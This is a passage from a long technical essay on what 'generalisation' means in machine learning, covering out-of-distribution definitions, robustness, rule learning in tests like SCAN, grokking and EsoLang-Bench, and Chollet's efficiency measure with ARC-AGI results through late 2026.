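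A few labelled target examples help a great deal. In their 2009 paper, Ben-David and colleagues also studied learners that minimise a mixture of the two errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source. This mixture differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$. In the example with the moved threshold, $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$ is 0.2, so equal weights halve the maximum difference to 0.1. More weight on the target reduces it further, but makes the result depend more on a few examples that may be unrepresentative.

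Otherwise the assurance has to come from knowledge of the subject. For example, a doctor may have good medical reasons to think that a diseased retina looks much the same in Thailand as elsewhere, which is a claim about $\lambda$.

### What counts as a different distribution

The bound applies to any two distributions, however similar. Researchers usually call data from a different distribution "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and they disagree about how different the data must be.

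*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* treats any difference between the training and test distributions as out-of-distribution (OOD). By that definition, a set of photographs with 51% cats is OOD for a model trained on a set with 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, reserves the term for data with vanishingly small probability density under the training distribution, and states that a model certainly cannot make predictions about such data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes far OOD inputs, such as a house shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, from near ones, such as a dog of a breed missing from the training set.

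*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that even "in-distribution" lacks a clear definition. One can degrade an image little by little, and no particular step takes it outside the distribution, so anyone who builds an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has to decide subjectively where the distribution ends. The paper suggests that it would be less ambiguous to call a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. That definition is sensible for a warning system, but it can't serve as a test of generalisation, because any set of strange images that the model classified accurately would count as in-distribution, and OOD accuracy would be low by definition.

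Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which asks only for a difference in distribution. They worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. In its place they distinguish four types of OOD data, which examples from other researchers' work can illustrate:

- Transformed distributions result from changing familiar data in some systematic way. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) mentions collections that add artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs and keep the original labels.
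- Related distributions come from a different source of the same kind of thing, such as scans from another hospital.
- Complement distributions contain what the training distribution left out. For the classifier of cats and dogs, these would be foxes, ducks and houses.
- Synthetic distributions are artificial, such as pictures from an image generator.

Even within one type of change, the error rate depends on how severe the change is. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) uses a simple example in which the measurements for each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the OOD version shifts both curves by the same amount. If the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at $-1$ and $+1$, a cut-off at 0 misclassifies 16% of cases. With the same cut-off, the error rate rises to 26% if both curves shift up by 1, and to 42% if they shift up by 2.

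Accuracy does not apply to the foxes and houses, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is right. The best a model can do is flag the picture as unfamiliar, which is a different skill from classifying a blurred cat correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also distinguishes generalising to shifted data from detecting it. A good score on blurred photographs is therefore no evidence of how a model handles foxes, although a paper could report either result as "OOD performance". Farquhar and Gal offer a template for stating the scope of the shift that researchers considered.

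### Robustness as a separate concept

Some philosophers of science would rather not call any of this generalisation. They use "robustness", which they define as a relation with four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever might change. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

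$$\text{dist}\big(T,\; T_{\text{do}(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\text{do}(M=m)$ means that someone intervenes to set the modifier to $m$. For the retina model, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the lighting, the domain the ten lighting levels that occur in a group of clinics, and the tolerance five percentage points.

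The definition covers the worst case. If accuracy falls by one point at nine of the lighting levels and by 30 points at the tenth, the model is not robust, even though the average fall is only 3.9 points. A single test set with equal numbers of photographs from all ten levels would show only the average fall.

The philosophers give several reasons for treating robustness as its own concept. Ordinary generalisation concerns a fixed distribution, while robustness concerns what happens when the distribution changes. The term "OOD generalisation" covers similar ground but does not specify which distribution is meant, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must also do well on the original distribution. Robustness can also apply to things other than accuracy, such as whether a system's explanation for a decision stays the same after a trivial change to the input. The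 philosophers add that robustness is causal, because it concerns what would happen under an intervention.

The complaint about missing conditions is fair, but it doesn't establish a separate concept, because someone who prefers the term "OOD generalisation" could name the distribution and the permitted drop in accuracy. The wider range of targets is a better argument for a separate concept, since the stability of an explanation is not a form of accuracy.

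A stable model can still be inaccurate, as can a model with a small generalisation gap. The philosophers therefore consider a model's robustness worth analysing only if the model generalises in the ordinary sense. Omar and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean consistency under rewording, which would count as robustness on this account.

The choice of definition affects what a buyer can infer from a claim that a model generalises. If generalisation means accuracy on new samples from the same distribution, the developers of the retina model could truthfully say that it generalised, and the Thai clinics would have had to ask separately whether it was robust to their lighting. If generalisation includes accuracy after a shift, the same claim would have been false, or at least incomplete until the developers listed the conditions they had tested. An advantage of calling accuracy after a shift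 "robustness" is that this term, unlike "generalisation", prompts buyers to ask what the model is robust to.

### Whether one shifted test can stand for others

A long list of conditions would be unnecessary if good performance under one shift predicted good performance under others, and researchers often proceed as if it does. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work on language models uses a single out-of-distribution (OOD) test set per task, and tests whether one is enough.

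Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They used eight datasets and removed the pairs labelled neutral, so each remaining question had a yes-or-no answer and guessing would score 50%. They fine-tuned seven language models from two families, OPT (with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (with 7, 13 and 32 billion), on 128, 64 or 32 examples. The examples came from either SNLI, which contains sentences based on image captions, or MNLI, which draws on ten genres of speech and writing. They used the other seven datasets as OOD tests.

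The largest model of each family, fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, had these accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | Contents | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | general inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
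| HANS | cases where simple shortcuts fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | examples collected to fool earlier models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | paraphrase puzzles made by scrambling words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears to generalise better than OLMo2 by 16 points when tested only on SciTail, but worse by 20 points when tested only on PAWS, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which dataset they chose.

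Accuracies like these can still rise and fall together for an uninteresting reason, which is that a model that has learned the original task better tends to do better everywhere. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many points during fine-tuning. For each OOD test, they fitted a curve that predicted the OOD accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy at the same moment. They then took the residual, the difference between the actual accuracy and the prediction. If the curve predicts 60% on HANS for a model with 90% on SNLI, and the model in fact scores 64%, the residual is $+4$ points. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals,

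$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

and it is positive if the moments when a model does surprisingly well on one test tend to be the moments when it does surprisingly well on the other.

They found no overall pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models, and fine-tuning on SNLI rather than MNLI made no substantial difference. The OPT models' OOD accuracies rose and fell mostly unpredictably during fine-tuning, while the OLMo2 models' were fairly steady.

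This seems to reverse an earlier, more encouraging finding about images. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that across many image classifiers, accuracy on the original test set closely predicted accuracy on several shifted ones, and the relationship was often linear. They also found exceptions, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals. For a while, improving ordinary accuracy seemed to be the main way to improve OOD accuracy.

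Miller and colleagues compared many models by their raw accuracy, whereas Boglioni and colleagues followed one model at a time and subtracted the part of OOD accuracy that ordinary accuracy predicts. If OOD accuracy followed ordinary accuracy exactly, the residuals would contain only noise and the partial correlations would still show no pattern, so the absence of a pattern does not refute the straight line. The accuracies in the table are better evidence against applying it to language models, since two models within two points of each other on SNLI are 20 points apart on PAWS.

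There are other reasons to be cautious about the partial correlations. Several of the accuracies are close to 50%, and when a model is more or less guessing, rises and falls in its accuracy may mean very little. The experiments cover only one task, with small fine-tuning sets and models much weaker than those of late 2026. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the pre-training data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets, a problem that affects any model trained on text from the web. Their advice to use several OOD test sets does not depend on the correlations, because switching between SciTail and PAWS reverses the ranking of the two largest models.

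## Generalisation as having learned the underlying rule

The accuracies reported so far don't show how a model arrives at its answers. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication tables will get every question up to 12 × 12 right, but may still not know how to multiply 13 by 17. Many cognitive scientists and linguists would say that this pupil has not generalised. In their view, a learner generalises by grasping the rule behind the examples, and demonstrates this by succeeding on cases that can't be solved from memory or by resemblance to old cases.

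Success on familiar combinations is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the underlying rule. With language models, the training text is so large that it may contain the test. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones.

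### A process, a product and an operator

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "generalisation". It can be the process of building general concepts or rules from examples, the product of that process, such as a category, a rule or a trained model, or an operator, meaning the product as applied to new data. For the mango shopper, the process is tasting a dozen mangoes and noticing a pattern, the product is the rule "soft orange ones are good", and the operator is that rule as used to choose tomorrow's mango.

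In statistical learning theory, generalisation is judged by the operator, which is the application of what was learned to new cases. The measure is how many mistakes the shopper makes on new mangoes, whether they use a rule, a list or a hunch. People who equate generalising with rule-learning care about the product, which is what the shopper has learned. Ilievski and colleagues think that humans tend to learn sparse concepts and rules while statistical AI tends to learn probability distributions, and that this is why the two generalise differently.

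Ilievski and colleagues also divide the process of generalisation into three types, following French. Abstraction turns concrete instances into a general schema, extension applies the schema to further situations, and analogy changes the schema to fit a new context. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* gives the example of a person who learns to walk shortest paths in New York and can do the same in Paris when given a map. Working out the method from many walks in New York would be abstraction, and using it in Paris would be extension. Adapting it to the underground, by counting changes of line instead of blocks, would be analogy. According to Ilievski and colleagues, the mathematical theories of generalisation deal mainly with abstraction and much less with the other two.

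A rule isn't always what one wants. No rule yields the capital of France, so a model has to memorise it.

### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

The rule-based view has long been used to object to neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. If minds combine symbols according to rules, systematicity needs no further explanation, because the same parts and the same rule produce both sentences. A neural network might learn to handle both, but they thought it might just as well learn only one.

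Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the objection testable in 2018 with SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Networks of the time scored above 99% when the test commands were chosen at random. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only as a one-word command, along with many commands built from other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best result was about 1%. On commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was about 21%.

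In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a kind of reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's old challenge. They trained a standard network on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so remembering earlier meanings was no use and only the way of combining words carried over. The network then followed new instructions about as well as people did. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), who review the psychology of generalisation, count this among the newer approaches that sometimes generalise better than humans. Lake and Baroni's result does not quite answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted the system's design, rather than specially chosen training tasks, to guarantee systematic behaviour. But it showed that an ordinary network can acquire such behaviour, and it shifted the debate to which kinds of training produce it.

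### How researchers test for a rule

SCAN contains two of the usual tests. New combinations of known parts are hard for a learner that has memorised whole items, and longer problems are hard for one that has memorised a template of fixed size. The other common test replaces the symbols. Gary Marcus and colleagues showed in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had listened to syllables in an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", could recognise the pattern in syllables they had never heard. No association between particular syllables could explain that. (Rule extrapolation, which Reizinger and colleagues study, is a related test in which the input breaks one rule of the training data and the model should go on following another.)

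Generalising from short problems to longer ones also matters in practice, because long examples can be scarce. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that in fields like theorem proving, the number of available examples falls rapidly as problems get longer, so a model has to learn from short ones. The paper also says that greater scale alone is unlikely to solve this.

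Moving to larger problems can hurt a model's performance more than moving to smaller ones. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three families of small models on grid puzzles and changed only the size of the grids between training and test. Scores fell by 40 to 59 percentage points when the models were trained on small grids and tested on large ones. In the other direction, scores fell by 14 and 6 points for two of the families and rose by 11 for the third. If these models had learned rules that didn't depend on grid size, neither change should have made much difference.

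### New maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested route-finding on new maps separately from route-finding over longer distances. Their maps were grids with some connections blocked. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on random walks over all the maps, showing it which points were neighbours. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes on one map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, the model had to write out the moves (north, south, east or west) without any working. Only a complete shortest route counted as correct.

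On three other maps, the model succeeded 94% of the time when the routes were no longer than those in fine-tuning. These maps were not entirely new, because the model had seen random walks on them. But it had never seen a shortest route there, so memorised routes do not easily explain the result. The variety of the questions mattered a good deal. Success fell to 82% when Tong and colleagues used fewer pairs of start and end points, with 32 answers for each, and kept the total number of examples the same.

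The model did much worse on longer routes. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into halves that were within the training length and gave them to the model as separate problems.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| A single half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given both halves correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

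The model could usually solve both halves of a long route but still often failed on the whole route, which Tong and colleagues call recursive instability. Difficult stretches within these routes therefore explain only a little of the decline.

Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the problem. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised the scores, but scores still fell steeply as routes got longer. Adding a small number of slightly longer routes to the training data did help. Success on routes of 30 moves rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 moves made up about 1% of the data. Routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made performance worse.

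### Letter strings and the "mirage"

The model in the map study had to answer immediately. Many language models instead write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning and might help them apply rules. To test this, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on a tiny artificial task, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained.

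The task uses two operations on strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one. The table shows the researchers' examples and the share of test items on which the model got both strings right.

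| Test | Combinations in training | Test item | Correct working | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 then F2 | APPL, F1 then F2 | NCCY, CCYN | 100% |
| Compositional | F1 then F2; F2 then F1; F2 then F2 | APPL, F1 then F1 | NCCY, APPL | 0.01% |
| Partly OOD | F1 then F1 | APPL, F1 then F2 | NCCY, CCYN | 0% |
| OOD | F2 then F2 | APPL, F1 then F1 | NCCY, APPL | 0% |

The OOD rows are not very informative about rules, because a model that has never seen F1 cannot tell what the label stands for. A person would fail too. The compositional row is striking because the model had been trained on both operations.

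Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning is a "brittle mirage", built from patterns in the training data. Their detailed results suggest a more specific account. In the compositional test, the model got the intermediate string right every time and the final string wrong almost every time. The researchers explain that it treated the new combination like the most similar one it knew, F1 then F2. In the training data for this test, F2 always followed an initial F1. The data therefore fit the rule "carry out the two operations in order" and the rule "if the first operation is F1, finish with F2" equally well. The model behaved as if it had learned the second. Three combinations were too few to distinguish the two rules, the same problem as with $y = x$ and its levelled-off rival.

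When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a very small portion of the missing combination (0.015%), the model quickly learned to handle that combination. So few examples could hardly have taught it each answer separately. They more likely ruled out the wrong rule and let the model reuse operations it could already perform.

Other failures are harder to excuse. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length seen in training. Inserting a stray symbol into the problem also made performance worse.

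The paper also presents a theorem about changes of distribution as the foundation for these results, but the theorem can't support them. It allows any amount of error when the training and test data have no items in common, as with a new combination. The same is true of the bound of Ben-David and colleagues when applied to the row of alternating points.

### Programs in obscure languages

Toy tasks don't show how the largest models would do. In *EsoLang-Bench* (March 2026), Sharma and Chopra tried to give such models known problems in unfamiliar symbols. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, and asked five leading models to solve them in five deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents by one. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and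 line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs look like plays. GitHub, the main public store of code, lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no combination of model, language and prompting method scored above 11.2%, even though the models had the full documentation. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. In Brainfuck the models usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, while most attempts in Whitespace and Unlambda were not valid programs.

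Within three months, these scores were badly out of date as a measure of what the same models could do, although they look like strong evidence that the models' programming skill was specific to Python. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave models a workspace in which they could edit files, run code without limit, and submit up to three answers per problem. The study left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. On the four languages tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker models still did poorly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 solving 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solving 11.3%. These scores are from June 2026, and the models already have successors.

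The strongest models often got there by avoiding the language. In one case Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes by hand, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program of 24,500 bytes, and that one passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this trick and made the agents write Brainfuck themselves, scores dropped sharply. For GPT-5.4 on the 80 Brainfuck problems, the two papers together give this progression:

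| Conditions | Solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback from running the code | 5 |
| Full workspace, Brainfuck written directly | 29 |
| Full workspace, free to generate Brainfuck from Python | 79 |

The conditions differ in more than one respect, so the differences between rows in this table don't isolate single causes. But the same model appears in every row, so anyone who claims that it had or had not learned to program in general needs to specify which row they are judging by.

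### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Since the 1960s, Noam Chomsky and other linguists have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say on a given occasion. People who lose track of a very long sentence still know its grammar. Most adults know how to multiply two eight-digit numbers but would get the answer wrong without paper. A person who knows the method but has a 1 in 200 chance of slipping at each step will get a 10-step problem right 95% of the time and a 200-step problem right 37% of the time, even though they use the same rule for both.

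So failure on long problems does not by itself show that a model has no rule. But if every failure counts as a slip in execution, no result could show that the rule is missing. The claim that a failure was a slip therefore needs independent evidence, and there are a few ways to look for it.

One is to check whether errors increase with route length as slips would. If the route-finding model had a fixed chance of error at every move, its success rate on a whole route should be about the square of its success rate on half of it. For routes of 31 to 40 moves, that would be 0.893 squared, or 80%, but the actual figure was 53%. Slips at a constant rate therefore account for about 20 of the 47 points that the model lost, and the other 27 need a different explanation. The model became less reliable at each move when the route was long. People may do so as well, out of fatigue or confusion, but the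 result rules out the simplest version of the excuse, in which the chance of a slip is constant.

Another way is to lighten the work without giving away the rule, as paper does for the person multiplying. The Python trick comes close. To write a program that generates Brainfuck, a model must have learned what the Brainfuck commands do, but Python handles the bookkeeping, such as tracking which memory cell holds which number. GPT-5.4's rise from 29 solved problems to 79 is good evidence that most of its remaining failures were bookkeeping errors. The model may have learned the language's rules during the session, from its documentation and a few experiments, but that would hardly count against it.

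Sharma and colleagues gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a written description of the winning strategy, and its Brainfuck score stayed at 12 out of 80. When they also gave it a small library of working Python tools, with no solutions to any of the problems, the score rose to 64. Haiku 4.5, also a weaker model, went from 4 to 3 with the description and to 7 with the library. Sonnet evidently had more trouble implementing the strategy than coming up with it. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first, because the library also contains knowledge about how to do arithmetic in Brainfuck.

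Researchers also question whether toy models can represent large ones. The map study used a network with eight layers, and the letter-string models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues respond that two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the letter strings. This partly answers the concern, although fine-tuning on such a narrow task might itself create a narrow habit. Tong and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and again found that it learned more from varied questions than from many solutions to each question. They did not repeat the test of length in that experiment. Researchers can know what a model has never seen only if they control its training, which they can currently do only for small models.

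A learner that generalises badly may have learned a rule that is too simple, rather than no rule at all. The letter-string model seems to have done this, and people do it too. In an experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learned to sort objects into two sets of categories, one that followed a simple rule and one that required weighing two features together. Both species learned both sets, but on new objects from the second, the rats did about as well as before while the people did substantially worse, apparently because they relied too heavily on rules. People also tend to treat a curved relationship as a straight line.

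### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

Any finite set of correct answers could come from either a rule or a large enough table of answers. Further tests make the table less plausible but never rule it out. Grading only the answers can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to apply operation F1 and then F2, and tested it on F2 and then F1. Its final answers were all correct even though its written steps were all wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could keep using the old order and still be right by luck.

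Written steps are still only behaviour, so some researchers look inside the network. The best-known success is in modular arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all of the rest right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

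By examining the trained network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network computes sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$ and combines them with a school identity,

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

With this and the matching identity for sines, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. With $k=40$, the same wrong answer scores $-0.61$. The network adds up the scores for a handful of values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. When the researchers deleted these components, the network's accuracy collapsed, but deleting the others did not reduce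 it.

This is a rule by any reasonable standard, though not the one people learn at school. The inspection also showed that the network had already formed much of this circular method while it was still failing on new pairs. Someone judging by its behaviour at that point would have wrongly concluded that it had learned only a table of answers. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

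The example also gives too favourable an impression of inspection. There are only 12,769 pairs, so testing them all shows exactly what the finished network computes, without looking inside it. Inspection would be most valuable when there are too many possible inputs to test, but it has made less progress in those cases. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) looked inside small models that plan routes on a grid of only 16 points. It identified how one model updates its position in the first layer and how it represents coordinates near the end, but left most of what happens in between unexplained. The causal analysis did not cover the models that had proved brittle, so their failures are also still unexplained.

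Even partial evidence from inside a model can be useful. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that training a model on longer problems in one task can help it solve longer problems in a related one, such as addition and subtraction with the digits reversed. As this transfer developed during training, the model's attention patterns on the two tasks, roughly which parts of the input it drew on, became more alike. This is consistent with the tasks sharing a procedure, though the experiments do not show when such sharing will occur.

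How much it matters whether a system has learned the underlying rule depends on why someone wants to know. Ilievski and colleagues think that for people and AI systems to work together, it is generally enough for the system's conclusions to match human concepts, whatever process produced them. The process becomes important when the person and the system disagree. If a doctor and a model diagnose different tumours, the doctor needs to know what the model based its answer on, which a record of past accuracy does not show.

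## Generalisation as learning new tasks quickly

Two systems can learn the same rule after very different amounts of practice, and some researchers think "generalisation" should refer to this difference. François Chollet gives the best-known version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task reveals little about the system, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

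People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and would probably learn other things well too. The same inference doesn't hold for a chess program, because its developers may have worked out how to play and built that into the program. Chollet therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

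### New to whom?

Chollet defines "system-centric" generalisation as the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, and "developer-aware" generalisation as the ability to handle situations that are new to its developers as well. The gap between training error and true risk concerns the system-centric kind. Suppose an engineer studies 500 photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them. Every photograph is new to the program, including those 500, but the engineer has already seen the 500, so only other photographs test developer-aware generalisation.

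Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because nothing can surprise it.
- Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many similar ones.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it.
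- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and that only humans and perhaps some other animals showed extreme generalisation.

### The efficiency measure

In Chollet's formal account, a learner practises a task and produces a program for it, which then runs in new situations without further help from the learner. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and $H(S)$ its length in bits. $H(S \mid z)$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ when given $z$, so it measures how much of the solution is missing from $z$.

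The learner's priors $P$ are the share of the solution that its initial state $L_0$ already supplies:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

Its experience $E$ adds up the relevant information that was new to the learner at each step of practice, where $L_t$ is its state at step $t$ and $d_t$ the data it then receives:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t)\big]$$

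The generalisation difficulty $GD$ is the share of the solution still missing from the initial learner and $B$ together, where $B$ is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid B, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

One task then contributes, roughly,

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

and Chollet averages this over possible courses of practice and over tasks, giving more weight to the tasks that people value.

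Suppose a solution takes 1,000 bits and three learners all reach a skill of 0.9. Two of them start with 200 of those bits. The fast one needs ten examples, each with 30 bits of useful information that it lacked. The slow one needs 100 examples because it absorbs only a little from each, and whatever it fails to absorb counts as new when it appears again. The third learner starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits, built in by its developer, so its generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.1.

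| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

An ordinary test would rank all three equal.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. Oddly, the formula gives a learner no credit when the simplest program that fits the practice data also works later, because the difficulty is then zero. On this measure, someone who sees three examples of $y = x$ and gets every later case right has shown no generalisation.

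Chollet accepts that this may seem counter-intuitive, but replies that a program must be longer to be ready for surprises. Suppose the only known points are $-0.75$ (false) and $0.15$ (true). The shortest rule might be "true if above zero". If $-0.1$ then turns out to be true, that rule fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. This is a fair point about some tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with Chollet's own puzzles, which often seem to call for the simplest rule that fits.

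The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a broader doubt about whether intelligence is just efficient learning, even if efficient learning is one sign of it.

### From puzzles to games

With the 2019 paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. To make the comparison with people fair, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning ideas about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to have from birth or soon after. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

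Each puzzle uses its own rule, so memorised answers are useless. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says that language models without step-by-step reasoning did badly for years, however much text they trained on. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, systems that kept training during the test had reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models soon did better.

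ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made each puzzle need several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation later concluded that developers could defeat the purpose of both versions without copying any test puzzles. A company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The test puzzles will then resemble ones the model has practised, so it needs little or no adaptation to solve them. As evidence that the format had become familiar, the foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)", the correct ARC colour code, in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

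ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The designers also changed the split between public and private data, with 25 public games and 110 private ones that deliberately use different mechanics. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

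The scoring also changed. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores about $(h/a)^2$ on that level, with a cap for levels where it needs fewer actions than the human. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. This brings the score closer to Chollet's idea, because a player gains experience of a game by taking actions. At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

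### Results at the end of 2026

That score did not last long. These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
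| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solves four-fifths of the harder puzzles but almost none of the games. The top models no longer show this split.

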